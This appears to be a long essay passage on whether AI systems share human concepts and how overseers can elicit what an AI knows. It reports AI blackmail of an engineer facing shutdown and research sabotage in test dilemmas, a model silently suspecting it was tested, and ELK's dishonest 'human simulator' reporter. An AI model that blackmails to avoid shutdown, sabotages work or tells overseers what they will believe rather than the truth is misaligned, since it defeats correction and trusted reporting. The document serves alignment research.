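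Rane and colleagues simulated this with three mazes. Each had a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks, some with lighter notches that a person could walk through. Both learners did about equally well with simulated people who understood the notches. When a simulated person preferred the pink goal but didn't understand the notches, the standard learner confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred pink. When 100 human participants watched the same paths, 70 per cent got this case right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. The joint learner's inferences correlated with the participants' at 0.97 and the standard learner's at 0.76, though there were only four cases to compare.

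The paper also gives an upper limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. The last term measures how far the person's picture is from the truth, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when someone thinks an open door is locked. At that maximum, if γ is above one half, the limit is higher than the largest possible loss. So the formula doesn't show how harmful such a mistake is, and the simulation is better evidence.

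The joint learner never adopts Alice's concepts. It knows that the buildings are unlocked and uses this to work out what she must believe. The result therefore supports the idea that an AI needs to represent people's concepts, but not that it needs to think in them. The researchers also made the task easier by telling the learner in advance which feature people might miss. A patient who never presses her call button may want to be left alone, or she may not know what the button is for. Her robot would have to think of the second possibility by itself, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless features like this.

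*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects to using reward functions for this purpose because they reduce hierarchical values to a single number. A robot might learn that a patient dislikes having her door open, but not that she wants privacy. It would then have no reason to expect her to mind staff discussing her in the corridor.

### Similarity judgments and ten human values

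Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a system learns values faster when its similarity judgments match people's. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 each scored the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness, with 20 people per value. They also collected similarity ratings from 20 language models.

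A simple learning program then represented the actions using only one model's similarity ratings. For 1,000 turns, it chose from 25 of the actions and received a score based on the human ratings. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

In a simplified version of the method, the program predicts the score of a new action by averaging the scores of old ones, weighted by similarity. Suppose the nurse has given the care robot 20 for a forced turn and 90 for fetching a blanket, and the robot now has to predict her score for pushing a spoon against a patient's closed lips. If it judges similarity as she does, the weights might be 0.9 for the forced turn and 0.1 for the blanket, and it predicts 27. If it compares arm movements instead, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, and it predicts 69. The feedback is the same in both cases, but the robot would leave the patient alone only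 in the first.

The table shows, for six of the ten values, the correlation between how human-like a model's similarity ratings were and the average score the program earned using them.

| Value | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

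Judging similarity as humans do helped models most with new actions, where an overseer would need it most. Placing the new actions near the right old ones was especially important. When Wynn and colleagues measured only pairs of new and old actions, the correlation for morality rose to 0.77. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find hard.

The evidence on safety during learning is more mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like ratings took slightly more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues report that the extra bad actions fell just below the cut-off of 50 and that seriously bad actions became rarer.

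The models with human-like ratings might just have been better models. To check this, Wynn and colleagues gradually mixed the human similarity ratings into each model's own, and results improved for every model. They also tried a similarity measure based only on the length of the descriptions. The program took 594 immoral actions in 1,000 turns with this measure, compared with 38 with the human ratings. But people may rate two actions as similar partly because they disapprove of both, so the human ratings may already have contained some of the moral judgments that the program was supposed to learn.

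Nine chat models that chose actions directly, without the learning program, took almost no immoral ones. Their average scores correlated only weakly (0.1) with how closely their similarity ratings matched people's. Human-like similarity ratings may therefore matter most for a system that starts out knowing little about what people approve of, such as a robot that has learned mainly from its own movements.

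### Where human and model categories differ

Unlike that study, which used actions, most comparisons between people and models use everyday objects. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used three classic 1970s psychology studies in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. People consider a robin a very typical bird, for example, and a penguin a less typical one. The researchers grouped the same items by their positions in the representations of more than 40 language models. They then compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. Using each model's best layer, the average score was about 0.55.

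The match was much weaker inside the categories. Shani and colleagues tested whether a model places "robin" closer to "bird" than it places "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2. BERT, a small, older model, did better, at 0.38. If the match is similarly weak inside "harm", a robot might identify roughly the right cases as harm but fail to distinguish clear ones, such as a fall, from doubtful ones, where the nurse would want it to hesitate.

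Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade between compression and detail. They score a set of categories C for items X by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their category).

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. Splitting eight items into two groups of four gives 1 bit, while splitting them into four pairs gives 2 bits but usually leaves less spread within each group. A lower L means a more efficient compromise. Every model's groups had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly.

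This conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shani and colleagues measured the spread in the models' own representations, and the method that formed the models' groups is designed to minimise that spread, so human categories were almost bound to do worse. The low typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference, but they come from open models, whose representations researchers can read, and the strongest closed models might do better.

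Researchers can also ask models for judgments instead of reading their representations. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects and found that 66 dimensions could account for the answers. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and the dimensions included "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The dimensions matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that the models that handled images as well as text agreed more with people's choices. Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical.

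Training on images may help AI concepts match human ones, because text leaves out much of what people know through their bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared people and language models on about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that the models matched people closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but less closely on sensory and motor features. GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and the study links this to GPT-4's training on images. A nursing home robot that learned its concepts from text might therefore understand "unfair" better than "sore", even if its job is to prevent sore skin.

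The clearest measurements of where AI and human concepts fail to match come from Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three photographs. Some sets had photographs from three very different categories, some had all three from a single category, and some had two from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of sets on which image models chose the same photograph as most people, where guessing would give 33 per cent.

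| Photographs | Before training on human judgments | After | One person's agreement with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| All from one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

The models can beat the last column because a majority answer is easier to predict than one person's choice. Before the extra training, they did best at the boundaries between categories, which fits Shani and colleagues' findings in language models. They did worst with very different things. For example, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their similar colours, textures and backgrounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two language models that also handle images, did about as well as the better image models or slightly better.

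The extra training began with an existing set of odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one image model to imitate these choices, used it to label ten million new sets of photographs, and trained other models on the labels. The retrained models represented the lizards as more similar to the other animals. They also did better on 32 of 40 tests of learning a new category from a single example.

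This poses a difficulty for premise 3. The models matched people least on the broadest distinctions, such as living versus non-living, which are closer to the general categories of a foundational ontology than distinctions between dog breeds are. But the models learned to draw these broad distinctions much more like people do, without being given a written hierarchy. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't recommend copying people exactly, since human judgments vary between individuals and cultures and contain mistakes. Their photographs also showed objects, so the results don't show whether similar training would work for consent in a nursing home.

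### Values written in ordinary language

AI companies already tell their systems what to value without having settled such questions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe as a 20,000-word document that plays a direct role in training. It states values in ordinary English and gives reasons for most of them, but has firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. The constitution relies on Claude having already learned what words like "honest" mean, whereas formal ontologies of values define each value by properties that a computer can check.

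*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how well training of this kind carries over to new situations. The tests placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted badly in 22 per cent of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

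A much smaller set of conversations worked even better, reducing the rate to about 1 per cent. In these, a person faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, so Claude had nothing to gain and no action to take. The quality of the advice made a large difference. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

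These results suggest that reasons carry over better than examples of good behaviour alone. Reasons also seem to affect what a model learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different statements of values, then gave them the same examples of good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. The learner that watched Alice had a similar problem, because what it concluded from her path depended on the beliefs it attributed to her.

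Training on examples close to the tests carried over less well to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. In their experiments, this kind of training also improved the test score without improving results on separate audits, and they say they don't fully understand why their better methods work. So a developer can't yet assume that a value will carry over just because the training included good reasons.

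### Having a concept without acting on it

A system can use a concept to predict people without pursuing what they value. Claude's blackmail shows that a system can also recognise a wrong and commit it anyway. Kutasov and colleagues quote reasoning in which a model noted that its plan could be considered blackmail, called the matter an ethical grey area, and decided that its assigned goal was more important. After the training on advice, a model in the same situation also correctly called the option blackmail, but rejected it.

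The advice data was also tiny for language-model training, at about three million tokens (words or parts of words). Claude had already read about blackmail in many novels and news reports, so this small amount of text probably changed what Claude did with the concept rather than teaching it what blackmail is.

In another test, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name in the story, and Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the name wasn't Claude. The model was the same in every version, so it presumably had the same concept of sabotage. The researchers think that an unfamiliar name makes the model less likely to act as the character it learned in safety training and more likely to act like AIs in fiction. They also found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers about "Claude's" beliefs than about their own. A model can therefore describe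 the constitution's values accurately without fully treating them as its own.

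## Overseeing an AI whose world model differs from ours

An overseer can still try to find out what an AI knows, even if she can't count on it to share her concepts or to act on the ones it shares. The head nurse might ask her robot whether a patient was frightened during the night. The robot's sensors recorded a great deal, so its world model may well contain the answer in some form. But she has to get a true answer from the robot with no other way to check it.

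### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery. The AI's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video they would approve of.

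Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might put a fake diamond on the pedestal, or make the camera show a diamond whatever happens, and the video would then look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video without representing the trick somewhere, so the system already holds the information people need.

An obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in English. People can train it on cases where they are sure what happened and hope that it stays truthful in harder ones. Let z be the predictor's internal state and v(z) the video it predicts. At least two very different reporters would fit the training data:

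- The *direct translator* works out from z where the diamond is.
- The *human simulator* takes only v(z), together with the planned actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
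| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two rows correctly but not the third. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score in training, and nobody can tell from the score which one they have. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

### Why shared words don't solve it

The human simulator understands the question even when it answers wrongly. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the AI understands the question, for example because it can predict how people would explain the words. It may know exactly what people mean by "diamond" and "vault" and still report that the diamond is in the vault when it isn't.

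A written ontology does not solve this problem. Suppose the owner and the builders agree to use BFO, and the reporter has to answer with statements such as LocatedIn(diamond, vault). Either reporter can do that. The human simulator's false statement breaks no axiom, because the ontology allows a diamond to be in a vault.

A defender of premise 3 could also require the predictor itself to model the world in the agreed categories. The owner could then read the diamond's location from the predictor's entry for it. This would work if the predictor relied on that entry. But the builders would have to train the predictor on cases labelled by people to fill in the entry. It could learn to record where people would believe the diamond was, while keeping the real location elsewhere.

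Similar concepts also help by making a direct translator simpler. A direct translator needs a rule for computing each human concept from the predictor's state, while a human simulator needs a description of how people reason. If the AI's concepts are close to human ones, the rules are short, and training that favours simple reporters will tend to find the translator. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, or something stranger, the rules could be longer than the description of human reasoning, and the same training would favour the simulator. The natural latents theorem can guarantee that a translation exists, but not that it is simpler than simulating a human.

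Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that compute slowly. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so looking up the answer might be faster than simulating a person. They thought this was more promising but not sufficient, since a person's reasoning may be easy to simulate in all the training cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge distinguishes situations that look the same on camera. A dishonest reporter could get that reward by varying its answers at random.

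These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it would fail on a real network. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they want methods that keep working however capable AI becomes. They also limit their aim by setting aside borderline questions. A full solution might tell the nurse that the robot turned a patient who was resisting, but it wouldn't settle whether that counted as harm.

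In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that within a year it would have made significant progress towards a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) or understood clearly why the problem was hard. ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for predictions that the model reaches in an unusual way, in order to distinguish a diamond that stays in place from one that only appears to. That could raise an alarm without translating the whole world model.

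The problem still had no general solution in late 2026. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that anyone who labels descriptions of a network's internal state as true or false in an experiment has either solved the problem or assumed it away. But researchers now have tools that sometimes recover information that real language models represent internally but leave out of their outputs.

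### Putting internal states into words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's internal representations as input and answer questions about them. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a conversation's tone and exercises in guessing the words before or after a passage. They then tested these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets.

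In one test, the model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. In another, the model followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. Both results are improvements, but an overseer would need much higher accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues add that the oracles often guess wrong and don't indicate when a guess is uncertain.

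An oracle also has to be asked the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their tool has two halves, both built from the model under study. The verbaliser V turns a representation h into a few paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor R tries to recover h from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

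‖h − R(V(h))‖².

This resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses English text instead of a list of features. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the representations.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one case, a user asked for a sum whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 itself and relied on that answer, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this.

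The method also found signs that the model suspected it was being tested. These appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced the suspicion. The rate was 4 per cent in ordinary coding sessions, where the two flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. The signs tended to become rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic, which supports interpreting them as suspicion. But the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected it was being tested.

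In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) came closer to testing latent knowledge directly. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better reading descriptions of its own internal states than reading the text itself. So its representations contained information that it couldn't report when asked. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, which leaves less for such descriptions to add.

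The descriptions also contain many false details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbaliser described a passage about Korean historical records and named a source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true.

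The training objective helps explain this, because a description only has to help the reconstructor recover the right representation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can do that and still describe the representation wrongly. Denamganaï tested one published autoencoder for this weakness, using its own reconstructor as the judge. The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

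With a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test may also be too harsh, because it counted all the original descriptions as true. Some probably contained errors, which would pull the score towards 50. Still, an overseer often needs this kind of distinction, such as the one between "the patient agreed and the robot turned her" and "the patient refused and the robot turned her", which differ by one word.

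Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judging model could also assess only claims that the text confirmed or contradicted. Likewise, in the vault example, people can reward a reporter for honesty only about things they can already check.

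Other errors are omissions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that, for twelve models trained to hide a word, the descriptions contained the word at only 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can make an oracle unable to detect particular concepts. So if a description doesn't mention a refusal, an overseer can't conclude that there wasn't one.

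She may also want to know what the robot would have done if she had been in the room. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that several tools of this kind, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour. For now, the descriptions are most useful as leads to follow up by other means, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them.

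### Teaching people the AI's concepts

A description in English can be accurate only if English has words for what the AI represents. Where it doesn't, people might learn the AI's concepts instead. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its representations that corresponded to particular ways of choosing moves. They kept the ones that another network could learn from examples and that didn't seem to appear in human games.

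Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's own moves in such positions, and tried new ones. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final positions than in the first. They hadn't shared the concepts beforehand, and nobody had given them a definition, so people can sometimes learn a machine's concept from examples.

Four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice. A grandmaster who finds the right moves may also have learned a slightly different concept that leads to the same moves, as Quine's linguist might with "gavagai". Chess is also an unusually easy test, because the AI and the players already share the board, the rules and the aim of winning.

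The position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025), proposes coining words for such concepts, because an existing word invites people to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. A new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. If the care robot tracks a combination of pressure, blood flow and muscle tension that appears two days before a sore, the nurses could name that combination, learn to recognise it from cases, and ask about it at the morning meeting.

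Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model new words by training only the numbers that represent each new word. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these examples are better evidence that a new word can direct a model than that people can learn an unfamiliar concept.

Teaching may also be too slow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost far more to train, in which case developers who insisted on understanding their systems would fall behind those who didn't. An overseer can reduce the burden by learning only the concepts relevant to what she cares about, but she has to know which ones those are.

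Even people who fully learned an AI's world model would still need a way to translate it into their own concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine people adopting whatever model of the world predicts best, and point out that it might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. They could then predict every frame of the video and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault.

### Checking a proof without following its ideas

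On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros govern how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. In symbols,

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People knew within a day that the proof was correct, although reading its 17 million lines at one line per second without a break would take a person more than six months.

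In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain how they checked a proof of the hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

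Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that people should test AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and mentions that Lean itself has had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that could let a false proof through. Using several checkers written in different programming languages makes it much less likely that one flaw will let a false proof past all of them. Someone could also prove a different statement that only looks like the famous one.

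The checkers had to agree on what the hypothesis means and which steps count as valid, but they didn't need to agree on why the proof works or know how anyone had thought of it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The software would have accepted the same file even if that suggestion had come from a concept no mathematician has.

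Mathlib's definitions are explicit categories that people fixed in advance, and Lean's rules give them a common foundation, as a defender of premise 3 can fairly point out. But the definitions and rules apply only to the finished proof. Claude could use any concepts during the search, as long as someone could write the result in Lean. The definitions also cover only mathematics, and the checkers didn't need to agree about objects, processes or qualities in general.

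### Where checks on results run out

Most consequences people care about have no equivalent of a proof checker. Nobody has an exact, vetted definition of harm, and even exact rules, like the kitchen checker's, work only when applied to correct facts.

Proofs are also unusually hard to fake. Everything that determines whether a proof is valid is in the file, and several people can run their own checkers on their own computers. In the nursing home, most of what matters happens outside the record. The robot could cover a bruise with a blanket or stand between the patient and the camera, and the morning inspection would find nothing wrong. Oversight by results fails in the same way in the vault. Its owner could install more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues think is sensible, but they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

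Mathematicians can also check proofs before using them, so rejecting a thousand bad ones wastes only computing time. The nurse learns about a fall after the patient has broken her hip, when rejecting the result can't undo the injury.

According to Premise 2, human statements can direct or check an AI only if something in its world model corresponds to the categories in those statements. The Lean proof is a clear exception for checking, because its checkers would have reached the same verdict even if nothing inside Claude had corresponded to "prime" or "zero". Where testing is easy and failure is harmless, people can also direct an AI partly by its results, since they can keep rejecting attempts until one passes without needing to know what the system was aiming at.

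The same exception applies to the nursing home's inspections and counts of falls, as long as the robot can't interfere with them. Staff can also limit the robot to actions they can stop or reverse.

The exception doesn't cover harm that nobody can observe in time, such as a silent patient's fear during the night. To prevent that harm, the robot needs something in its world model that tracks her fear, and it must act on what it tracks. The nurse also needs a way to tell whether the robot's report describes the patient or only what the nurse would believe.
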